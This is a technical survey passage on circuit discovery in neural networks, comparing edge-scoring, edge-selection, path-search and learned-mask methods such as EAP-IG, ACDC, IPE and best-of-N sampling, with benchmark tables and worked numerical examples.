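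ILP's circuit is better only if the edge scores are right, and in this example they can't all be right. Each node has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so exact patching would give both edges of a route the same effect. At least one of the scores 9 and 1 must therefore be wrong, and ILP chose the route through B because of the 9. Maximising the total score can lead to a circuit being chosen because of errors like this one.

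Researchers must also decide whether to rank edges by their raw scores or their absolute values. Ranking by raw score favours edges that promote the right answer, while ranking by absolute value also selects edges that work against it, such as those from the Negative Name Mover Heads. Mueller and colleagues use raw scores to build the circuits they test for CPR and absolute values for those they test for CMD. This explains how EAP-IG could have both a CPR far above 1 and a CMD near 0 for IOI in Gemma-2, since the two rules produced different circuits from the same edge scores.

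### Learning a mask

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn which edges to keep without a separate scoring stage. They give each edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the edge carries its normal value, at 0 it carries a replacement, and in between it carries a mixture of the two. DiscoGP uses zeros as the replacement values, and Edge Pruning uses values from a corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss combines the circuit's error with a penalty on the number of edges it keeps.

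Because the masks change together, the value of one edge can depend on which others remain. At an OR gate, where EAP misses both inputs, a mask method is penalized for error if it removes both and for lost sparsity if it keeps both, so it tends to keep one. This makes it better suited than EAP to finding a small faithful circuit, though not a complete one.

Edge Pruning discourages masks such as 0.3, which would leave an edge partly on and be hard to interpret. As Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, it adds random noise to the masks during training, stretches their range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many masks can therefore reach exactly 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning in 2024 and tested it on two networks compiled with Tracr. They recovered both known circuits exactly,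 although such networks have no backup heads to complicate the search.

### Different scores with the same selection rule

Hanna and colleagues used greedy selection with EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and exact effects, so differences between the resulting circuits come from the scores. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits found with EAP were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scores were too low for the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for the task, and the circuits also included many heads with no incoming edges. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning left nothing. The same problem arose when they selected edges by a threshold, so changing the selection rule did not make up for the bad scores.

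On IOI, circuits based on exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. This gap appeared when the scores measured effects on the logit difference but not when they measured KL divergence. On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence beat exact patching and reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges. Exact patching gives the true effect of removing one edge, but building a circuit removes thousands at once. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit might score highly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

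They also found that a circuit can include most of the expected nodes and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. Earlier papers had judged EAP by this kind of overlap.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark repeats such comparisons on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Its four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Each task's results cover only models that can do it reasonably well, so GPT-2 small appears only for IOI.

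Mueller and colleagues took the top n edges for every method except information flow routes. That method scores an edge by how closely the source's output resembles the target's input, then scales the scores so that they sum to 1 across the edges into each node. A node's only incoming edge would therefore score 1 even if the node had nothing to do with the task. Since scores aren't comparable between nodes, this method needs greedy selection.

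The table shows results for three task-model combinations on which all the listed methods ran. Each cell gives CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better).

| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
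| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

EAP-IG had the best average on both measures across the benchmark. Exact patching was best for IOI in GPT-2 small but much worse in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it tests each edge separately and because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. Uniform gradient sampling, a mask method from Li and Janson, has a CPR close to 1 on IOI because it trains circuits to match the model, not to exceed it. It needed too much memory for the larger models.

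EAP and EAP-IG almost match exact patching on CMD in the first column, although Hanna and colleagues found a large gap on the same task. Both results can be right, because very small circuits have little effect on CMD. Hanna and colleagues focused on circuits of up to 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, and a shortfall of 0.4 across that range adds only about 0.012 to CMD.

The ablation used during scoring also affects the results. When EAP used average values instead of values from the corrupted prompt, its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Switching from EAP to exact patching made much less difference. The benchmark always tests circuits with counterfactual ablation, so methods that also use it for scoring have an advantage.

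For one part of the benchmark, the correct edges are known because Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform IOI with a prescribed circuit. They measured how often an edge from that circuit outscores an edge from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores should get about 0.5. EAP-IG got 0.71, while EAP with average values got 0.78, despite its poor faithfulness in GPT-2 small. A slower variant of EAP-IG, which blends activations inside the network instead of input embeddings, did best with 0.81. Exact patching got 0.28. Random scores got 0.44, so small differences may be noise, and the test covers only one network. Still, the ranking differs enough from the faithfulness ranking that a lead on CMD or CPR is weak evidence that a method finds the right edges.

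### Different selection rules with the same scores

In the benchmark's 2025 shared task, Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG for scoring edges and tried three changes to improve how edges are selected. Most teams had worked on improving the scores.

The first was ILP. The second was a ratio rule that reserved a set share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then filled the remaining places by absolute value. The third was bootstrapping, which scored the edges on ten resampled sets of prompts and discarded those whose scores didn't have a consistent sign. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score were positive in some samples and negative in others.

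They compared each change with greedy selection on six combinations of task and model, using validation prompts:

| Change | CMD improved | CPR improved |
|---|---|---|
| ILP | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Ratio rule | 3 of 6 | Not tested |
| Bootstrapping | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Only bootstrapping gave a consistent gain, raising CPR by 1% to 16%. It works by removing unreliable scores, although Nikankin and colleagues present it as part of selection. Bootstrapping also worsened CMD on four combinations, once by a factor of 11. The ratio rule nearly halved CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, from 0.041 to 0.022, but the researchers had tuned the ratio on the same validation prompts.

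ILP's results are the most useful for separating the effects of edge scoring and edge selection. In early experiments, ILP found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy method did, but they were not much more faithful. The greedy method's failure to find the highest total was evidently not the main limit on its faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores differ too much from the edges' real importance for better optimisation to help. The edges' effects may also not be additive, in which case even exact scores for single edges would not identify the best set.

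On the public test prompts, the combinations chosen by Nikankin and colleagues beat the greedy baseline in four of six cases on each measure, though the gains in CMD were tiny, at most 0.003. How the baseline selects edges is somewhat unclear, because Nikankin and colleagues describe the benchmark's standard method as greedy, whereas Mueller and colleagues say they took the top n edges. For IOI in Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues report a baseline CPR of 5.62, compared with 3.20 in the benchmark's own table, and their entry scored 3.01 on the hidden test set. Comparing methods within a paper is therefore safer than comparing them between papers.

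Arad and colleagues report the combined entry's CMD on nine task and model combinations. In eight, it is within 0.01 of EAP-IG's, but for multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. So far, more careful selection has helped only slightly and unreliably on this benchmark.

### Combining scoring methods

The shared task's largest gains in CPR came from new edge scores. Mondorf and colleagues combined methods because they reasoned that different methods might overlook different edges. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both variants of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting masks for Edge Pruning, which refines them over 1,000 training steps. Masks show only how important an edge is, so the researchers took each edge's sign either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of a performance measure. A hybrid ensemble averages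 all four sets of scores.

These are the averages over three combinations of task and model on the hidden test set:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 1.83 |

The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR, but no ensemble improved average CMD. The rise in CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference even more, because both values are well above the CPR of a perfect match. Mondorf and colleagues tuned their settings to minimise CMD − CPR, which favours exaggeration. Their method is better at finding edges that promote the right answer but no better at finding circuits that behave like the model. A third team, which scored whole paths, also did well on IOI in GPT-2 small.

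### Measuring again after each removal

EAP-IG scores every edge once, in the intact model, but an edge can become more important after others are removed. ACDC accounts for this by measuring effects in the graph that remains. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) compared ACDC with greedy EAP-IG and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to remove edges. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step, it removes up to 30 edges, or all edges leaving one node, and then observes the circuit's faithfulness. Khadka trained one policy on variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then briefly adapted it to seven new behaviours.

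The table shows how many edges each of the three methods needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means no KL divergence from GPT-2 small and 0 is the score of the empty circuit. For EAP-IG, it shows the better result from two choices of loss.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | Not reached |
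| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country and capital | Not reached | 3,000 | Not reached |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

Khadka credits ACDC with the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours, but these figures support only eight. EAP-IG needed three fewer edges for acronyms, and ACDC's faithfulness never exceeded 0.72 on country and capital. The close results are also weak evidence of which algorithm finds smaller circuits, because the EAP-IG circuits had round numbers of edges. The 100-edge EAP-IG circuit for gendered pronouns had a faithfulness of 0.98, so a smaller one might well have reached 0.9.

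The gaps on IOI, multiple choice and the syllogisms are too large to explain in this way. For these behaviours, a researcher using EAP-IG would conclude that the mechanism was at least several times less sparse than a researcher using ACDC would. ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 runs of the model per behaviour to find its smaller circuits, whereas EAP-IG's selection stage needs none. However, each behaviour had only 20 pairs of prompts, and a search that checks thousands of edges against so few may partly fit those particular examples.

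ACDC differs from EAP-IG in both stages, since it uses exact effects and updates them as the circuit shrinks. The policy starts from EAP-IG's scores, so comparing the two roughly indicates what repeated measurement adds. On nine of the ten behaviours, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made from the same number of top-scoring edges. Khadka found that top-n selection would have left out 30% to 50% of the policy's edges.

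This comparison favours the policy in two ways. Khadka kept the most faithful of the policy's sixteen attempts but gave top-n selection only one, and the top-scoring edges may not have formed connected circuits. Khadka also reports that deleting the lower-ranked edges reduced faithfulness on nine behaviours, but deleting a third or more of almost any small circuit would probably do that. Replacing ACDC with the policy wouldn't save compute either, because the policy takes about 2,500 runs per behaviour, plus 40,000 to adapt to a new one and 600,000 for the original training.

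### When the scores may fit one model better than another

If circuit size depends this much on the algorithm, applying the same algorithm to two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of their sparsity. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One copy had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which exposes the model to small changes in its token embeddings chosen to raise its loss. Both remained over 99% accurate on IOI. Elimadi then scored their edges with EAP-IG, kept the top n, and recorded the first tested size that reached each level of faithfulness:

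| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

At 95% faithfulness, the ordinary model needed about half of the edges in its graph, eight times as many as the adversarially trained model. At 70%, it needed fewer edges than the adversarially trained model. Elimadi found the same advantage for adversarial training at 90% and 95% with other training strengths and with a second text dataset, and concluded that adversarial training produces smaller circuits when high faithfulness is required.

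The difference could also come from EAP-IG's scores. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to changes in its token embeddings, and EAP-IG estimates effects by blending those embeddings. If the model's output changes more smoothly along the blend, the gradients may rank its edges more accurately, and top-n selection would then need fewer edges even if the underlying mechanism were no smaller. Running ACDC on both models would help separate the two explanations. If the gap at 95% disappeared, it would have come from EAP-IG's scores rather than from the circuits.

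## Path search and the width of the search

Most of the algorithms described so far score edges one at a time, but researchers usually explain a mechanism as a path. In the IOI circuit, for example, the signal that a name has occurred twice passes from a Duplicate Token Head to an S-Inhibition Head, then to a Name Mover Head and the output. High scores on two adjoining edges don't show that one signal travels along both. The node between them may send the first edge's signal elsewhere, and the signal on the second edge may come from a different input. Several recent methods therefore score whole paths.

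GPT-2 small has 95 quadrillion paths, because each layer multiplies the number of paths by 26. A computer that checked a million paths per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Doubling the number of layers would roughly quadruple the number of edges but square the number of paths. A practical method therefore has to build paths step by step and abandon most of them before they are complete, so its results depend on which paths it keeps.

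### Three meanings of width

The "width" of a path search or a path explanation can mean three different things:

| What one counts | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Partial paths kept at each step of the search (the beam width) | Which paths the search can find |
| Units kept in each layer | How much of the network the explanation covers |
| Paths kept in the final circuit | How sparse the explanation is |

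The width of a path search and the size of the circuit it reports can vary separately. A search might keep 10,000 partial paths at every step and report only the best ten, so a wider search takes more computing time but need not produce a larger circuit.

In *NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage), Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the number of neurons kept per layer in image classifiers. Their "critical decision path" can include several neurons in each layer. To find it, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, dividing the output score among the neurons of each layer. In each layer they kept the neurons with the largest positive shares until these shares added up to more than a fraction α of the score. The width of the path is the average proportion of neurons kept per layer.

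The table shows their results for VGG16, a network they trained on ten categories of ImageNet photographs. Overlap is the number of neurons that two images' paths share, divided by the number in either path.

| α | Width | Predictions that change when everything outside the path is zero | Overlap, same category | Overlap, different categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41.1% | 12.5% | 54.9% | 32.2% |
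| 0.8 | 51.9% | 13.9% | 60.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.9 | 65.9% | 13.2% | 70.9% | 55.8% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Only the widest path preserved nearly all the predictions, but it contained almost the whole network, so it was nearly the same for every category. Much of the overlap between paths at large widths is due to chance, since two random selections of 66% of the neurons would overlap by about 49%. When the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-10, a width of 17.9% preserved all but 0.1% of predictions. The width required for a faithful explanation therefore depends on what the network has learned.

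### What a narrow search misses

At each step, beam search extends only the highest-scoring partial paths, up to a fixed number called the beam width. Suppose a path's score is the product of its step scores, and the search can step back from the output to node A, which scores 0.6, or node B, which scores 0.5. The best continuation from A scores 0.3 and the best from B scores 0.9. With a beam width of 1, the search keeps only A and ends with a path that scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With a width of 2, it also keeps B and finds the better path, which scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Greedy edge selection can fail in the same way when it rejects a weak edge that leads to a strong one.

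A wider beam helps here but doesn't guarantee finding the best path. If a third node, C, scored 0.4 and its best continuation scored 1.5, the best path would go through C and score 0.6, and a beam of width 2 would miss it. Instead of fixing the width, some methods keep every partial path that scores above a threshold, but a threshold of 0.55 would still drop B.

Paths that cancel cause a harder problem. Suppose node N adds up its inputs and passes the result to the output. It receives +2 along one path and −2 along another, so its value is 0 and ablating it changes nothing. A search that works backwards from the output gives N a score of 0 and excludes it at any positive threshold. The search then never examines the two paths into N, although removing either one alone would change the output by 2.

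Measuring faithfulness wouldn't reveal this omission on prompts where the two paths cancel, because a circuit without either path gives the same output as the model. But if the −2 path is inactive on another prompt, the model's output rises by 2 and the circuit's does not. The search could therefore miss a mechanism in which one signal suppresses another when it is run on prompts where the suppression works.

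### Removing one path at a time

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), were the team that scored whole paths in the 2025 shared task. Their method removes what one path carries while everything else in the model keeps its usual value. For a path from a to b to c to the output, it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the input and output of every node.
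2. Subtract a's output from b's input, recompute b, and record how much b's output changes.
3. Add that change to c's input, recompute c, and record how much c's output changes.
4. Add c's change to the final residual stream and compute the new logits.

In symbols, where f is the function that a node computes, x is its usual input, and Δ is the change in its output,

Δa = −f(a; x),  Δb = f(b; x + Δa) − f(b; x),  Δc = f(c; x + Δb) − f(c; x)

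Suppose b doubles its input and receives 3 from a and 1 from elsewhere, so it normally outputs 8. Without a's contribution it outputs 2, a change of −6. Node c adds the 8 from b to −5 from another node and applies a ReLU, so it normally outputs 3. When b's output drops to 2, c's input becomes −3 and its output becomes 0, a change of −3. The path therefore contributes 3 to the output. If b also feeds some other node, that node still receives 8, so the method doesn't measure several paths at once. A counterfactual version replaces a's output with its value on another prompt instead of subtracting it.

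To choose which paths to test, Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits. They try every node that could come before the current partial path and measure the effect of everything that node sends along it. If this effect reaches a threshold, they add the node to the path and repeat the search from there until the path reaches the input.

This search is reliable only if a complete path never contributes more than the partial path it extends. Brunello and colleagues state this as an assumption and support it by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence on the output. This tendency is not a mathematical limit, and it fails at node N, where the partial path from N to the output scores 0 but its two extensions contribute +2 and −2.

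On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. Neither figure accounts for nodes or edges the search found outside the published circuit, so the whole graph would score 100% on both. High node recovery is also weak evidence of faithfulness, as Hanna and colleagues had shown for EAP.

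The shared-task benchmark gives more direct evidence. Each cell in the table gives CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| IPE, counterfactual values | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

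With counterfactual values, IPE nearly matched exact edge patching in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 it did only somewhat better than random scores. Brunello and colleagues suggest that their search was too narrow for the larger model. Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more paths, and a path search can repeatedly return the same edges and find few new ones. They expect a lower threshold or a larger candidate budget to help.

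They did not test this explanation, and a narrow search may not be the only cause. Exact edge patching tests every edge, but it also did much worse on IOI in Qwen-2.5, perhaps partly because it tests each edge separately. Testing paths separately could cause a similar problem, because removing one of two redundant paths may have no effect.

The benchmark's score also does not depend on keeping a path's edges together. The benchmark requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it. The highest-scoring edges may then come from different paths and fail to connect.

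### Finding the strongest paths without missing any

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, replace the assumption about partial paths with a true upper bound. Their method measures how much each path contributes as the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image of interest. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and let A₀, A₁, …, A_L be the activities of the units along a path, from an input pixel to the output. The path's contribution is

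C(path) = ∫ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (dA₀/dα) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Each factor except the last is the slope of one unit's activity with respect to the unit before it. The last factor is the rate at which the pixel changes. Multiplying the factors gives the rate at which the output changes because of this path alone, and integrating that rate gives the path's total contribution. By the chain rule, the output's full rate of change is the sum of these products over all paths, so the contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output between the baseline and the image. Liu and colleagues call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score for circuits. They note that an earlier measure, influence paths, has an equivalent formula.

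A small network illustrates the measure. It computes d = a + b − c, where c = a × b. With a baseline of zero and inputs a = b = 2, the output is 0. Each input has a direct path to d and a second path through c. The direct path from a contributes 2. For the path from a through c, both inputs equal 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope of c with respect to a is therefore 2α, the slope of d with respect to c is −1, and a changes at a rate of 2. The contribution is the integral of −4α, which is −2. The two paths from b contribute the same amounts, so the total is 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, which matches the output.

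Removing paths one at a time gives a different answer. Cutting a's path to c makes c zero and raises the output by 4, and so does cutting b's. Since c needs both inputs, this counts the same product twice. If we start with every path removed and restore only one of the paths through c, the output doesn't change, because the other input to c is still missing. The contribution of −2 is the average of a path's effects in these two cases, −4 and 0. The average is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show that c needs both inputs.

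The contributions of the two paths from a add up to zero, so ranking nodes by their total contribution would discard a, even though setting a to 0 would change the output from 0 to 2.

To find the strongest paths, Liu and colleagues calculate an upper bound on how strong any completion of each partial path can be. They first work backwards from the output to find, for each neuron, the largest product of absolute slopes along any route to the output. They then multiply the value for the neuron where the partial path ends by the product of absolute slopes along that path. Absolute values don't cancel, so node N would have an upper bound of 2 instead of a score of 0. In the earlier beam example, the upper bounds would be 0.18 for A and 0.45 for B, so the search would extend B first.

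The search keeps all partial paths in a queue and always extends the one with the highest upper bound on strength. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, no remaining path can be stronger, so the search can report it. The search has no preset beam width because the queue grows as needed.

The bound can be loose because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and the best continuation may differ from step to step. Suppose there are two steps with equal weight. One continuation has a slope of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another has 0 and then 1. Each continuation contributes 0.5, but the bound is 1 because it uses the best slope at each step. Loose bounds slow the search without making it less accurate, and Liu and colleagues give no worst-case limit on its running time.

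The search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, in 11 minutes on a laptop. It needed up to 80 gigabytes of memory, though. Storing the slopes between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes, so the method doesn't yet extend to language models at the level of single neurons.

### Are networks sparser when described by paths?

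Liu and colleagues used this search to find how few paths, edges or neurons account for half of the change in the output. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They report the shares, and the approximate counts follow from the size of the network.

| Unit | Share needed for half of the output change | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Less than 0.1% | Up to 1.6 million of 1.6 billion |
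| Edges in a layer | About 1% | 160 of 16,384, between two hidden layers |
| Neurons in a layer | Almost 10% | 12 of 128 |

They conclude that the network's computation is much sparser at the level of paths. The share of paths needed is indeed smaller than the share of neurons, but a person would find an explanation with 12 neurons easier to read than one with a million paths. Part of the difference is also arithmetic, because keeping 10% of the neurons in each of three layers keeps only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the paths through them. Large positive and negative contributions can also cancel, so half of the net change in the output may be much less than half of the activity behind it.

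In their comparison, a beam search that picked the most important edges layer by layer had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested before it found all the strongest ones. A beam search over the most important neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many. To be sure of finding the top 1,000 paths, one would need roughly 100,000 candidates from edges or 10 million from neurons. Important paths in this network therefore often run through units that don't look important by themselves.

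Cancellation explains some of this. One first-layer neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". Liu and colleagues found that this small total came from strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancelled. For every neuron in the layer, they then calculated the ratio of the sum of all contributions, ignoring signs, to the net contribution. The ratio was about three times higher when they split a neuron's effect into paths than into edges, and networks trained from three random starting points gave similar results.

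They also tested the contributions by replacing all the positive paths from the neuron, or all the negative ones, with baseline values. The output changed by about as much as the summed contributions predicted, so the cancelling paths have real effects and don't merely come from the way the formula divides up the output.

Evidence from other networks is narrower. In a model of the mouse retina, Liu and colleagues grouped neurons by cell type, which left only 256 paths. For one cell at one moment, three of these paths together correlated at 0.95 with the pattern of light the cell responded to. In an image-classifying transformer, they examined pairs of attention heads and again found positive and negative effects that partly cancelled. The figures of 100 times, and 100 times again, come only from the digit classifier and may not hold for a language model.

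### Skill paths

Even after scoring every path, researchers would still have to decide which ones belong to the behaviour of interest. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these paths from the rest in GPT-2 small. They look for chains of components behind three skills: using the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and following a pattern set by examples in the prompt.

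They run ACDC on small groups of prompts and on two altered versions of each prompt, one with only the background text and one with only the last token. A skill path is a chain that appears in the circuit for the original prompts but not in the circuit for either altered version, and does so often enough to pass a threshold. This gives between 325 and 622 paths per set of prompts.

Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude background and last-token effects from skill paths, and they acknowledge that the paths therefore can't reproduce the model's output. Since the usual faithfulness test doesn't apply, they removed the paths instead, and the model then gave its original answer at most 8% of the time. Removing 500 random paths left it correct on 18% to 30% of prompts, so the skill paths matter more than random ones, but the random removals were also very damaging. Removing the paths for one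 skill harmed the other skills about as much as that one. Chen and colleagues expect this where complex skills build on simpler ones, but the removal test then can't show that a path belongs to one skill in particular.

Splitting up each layer this way may hide some mechanisms entirely. An MLP's response to two inputs together usually differs from the sum of its responses to each, so the method adds a compensation term for the difference and leaves that term out of the paths. The AND gate described earlier responds only when both inputs are present, so its whole output would be in the compensation term, and no skill path could include it.

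### Keeping several candidate circuits

Another way to widen a search is to keep several complete circuits and choose among them at the end. *Explaining the Explainer* used an evolutionary search of this kind on a transformer that finds formulas to fit data.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that the search kept a population of 40 candidate circuits for 250 generations. For some operations the search ended with one circuit and for others with a class of them, as we would expect if several circuits can be equally good.

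Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use several candidates to explain a model's answer to a single prompt, such as one exam question. They first had to change the faithfulness score, because the usual formula divides by the gap between the model's score on the original prompt and its score on a corrupted one. This gap is normally large when averaged over many similar sentences, but for one prompt it can be close to zero or negative.

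In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 on a marketing question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while a circuit with 5,000 edges scored 0.10. By the usual formula, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2. On another question, the model scored higher on the corrupted version than on the original, so a circuit that scored lower than the model had a faithfulness above 1.

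Their replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

NDF(C) = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

Here m(∅) is the model's score on the corrupted prompt. A circuit with an ordinary faithfulness of 0.8 and one with 1.2 both have an NDF of 0.8, and the circuit for the marketing question gets 0. The score always lies between 0 and 1, which stops a few extreme prompts from dominating an average. But it gives 0 both to a circuit that does nothing and to one that doubles the model's preference. Random circuits average 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice tasks, which makes an NDF of 0.6 less impressive.

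To find a circuit for one question, Wu and Barez use a method called best-of-N sampling:

1. A language model writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge separately for the original and for each paraphrase.
3. The top edges from each set of scores form ten circuits of the same size.
4. The researchers test all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

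On MMLU exam questions, the best circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well when it used scores from the original question alone. A researcher who tried only one candidate would therefore conclude that the model uses half of its edges to answer a question, when a far smaller circuit gives a similar result.

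Adding paraphrases never lowers the best score, but each one helps less than the last. Averaging the ten sets of scores into one did not help, and neither did calculating the gradients more precisely. EAP-IG with 1,000 steps took longer than best-of-N with nine paraphrases and still found worse circuits. In this setting, trying more candidates was a better use of computing time than refining the scores for one.

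Some of the gain may come from choosing the best circuit on the same question used to score it. If each of ten independent circuits had a 10% chance of reaching 0.6 by luck, at least one would do so 65% of the time. Wu and Barez tested a version of this concern by taking the best of ten random circuits. Its score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck with random edges can't explain the result. They also randomly replaced 10% or 30% of the edges in an EAP-IG circuit and kept the best variant. This also found some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. A stricter test would check whether the chosen circuit also works on a paraphrase not used to select it.

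The choice also depends on the score being right. Geng and colleagues point out that when faithfulness misranks two circuits from the same method, it can lead the researcher to reject the better one after the search has already found it. A larger set of candidates creates more opportunities for this mistake. Most of the misrankings they found with counterfactual ablation, which Wu and Barez also use, were near ties, so the typical loss may be small.

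The ten candidates are related explanations. For one IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges: one for the task as a whole, one from the sentence itself and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, so a search that used only that sentence would have missed them. The 66 shared edges resemble the shared core in the copying study, but they make up only 13% of each circuit.

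Wu and Barez also tested whether a circuit's NDF predicts how much its features can be used to reduce gender bias. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype, and compared the best and worst of ten circuits by NDF for each prompt. Setting the learned features related to gender in each circuit to zero reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits also had a larger effect per feature (0.073 compared with 0.014), so their advantage did not come only from containing more gender features. However, Wu and Barez chose prompts for which at least one circuit had an NDF above 0.8, so the result may not extend to the exam questions, where even the best small circuits averaged about 0.6.

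## Circuit size measured in heads, neurons and learned features

A circuit's size depends on what counts as one part. If 100 neurons share a signal equally, as in the earlier example, a circuit of neurons needs 90 of them for a faithfulness of 0.9. If we instead count the pattern formed by all 100 activities as one unit, a single node recovers the whole signal. Counting the entire MLP as one unit would also give a single node, but that node would include everything else the MLP computes. Learned features are an attempt to find such patterns automatically, without including the MLP's other computations.

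### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activity of one component of a language model, such as the output of an MLP. It rewrites the activity vector x as a sum:

x = Σ f(i) v(i) + b + ε

Each learned feature v(i) is a fixed direction, and f(i) is how strongly that feature is present for the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part not described by the features. Training penalises both the size of the error and the sum of the f(i). The second penalty pushes most of the f(i) to zero, so a few features from a large dictionary describe each input.

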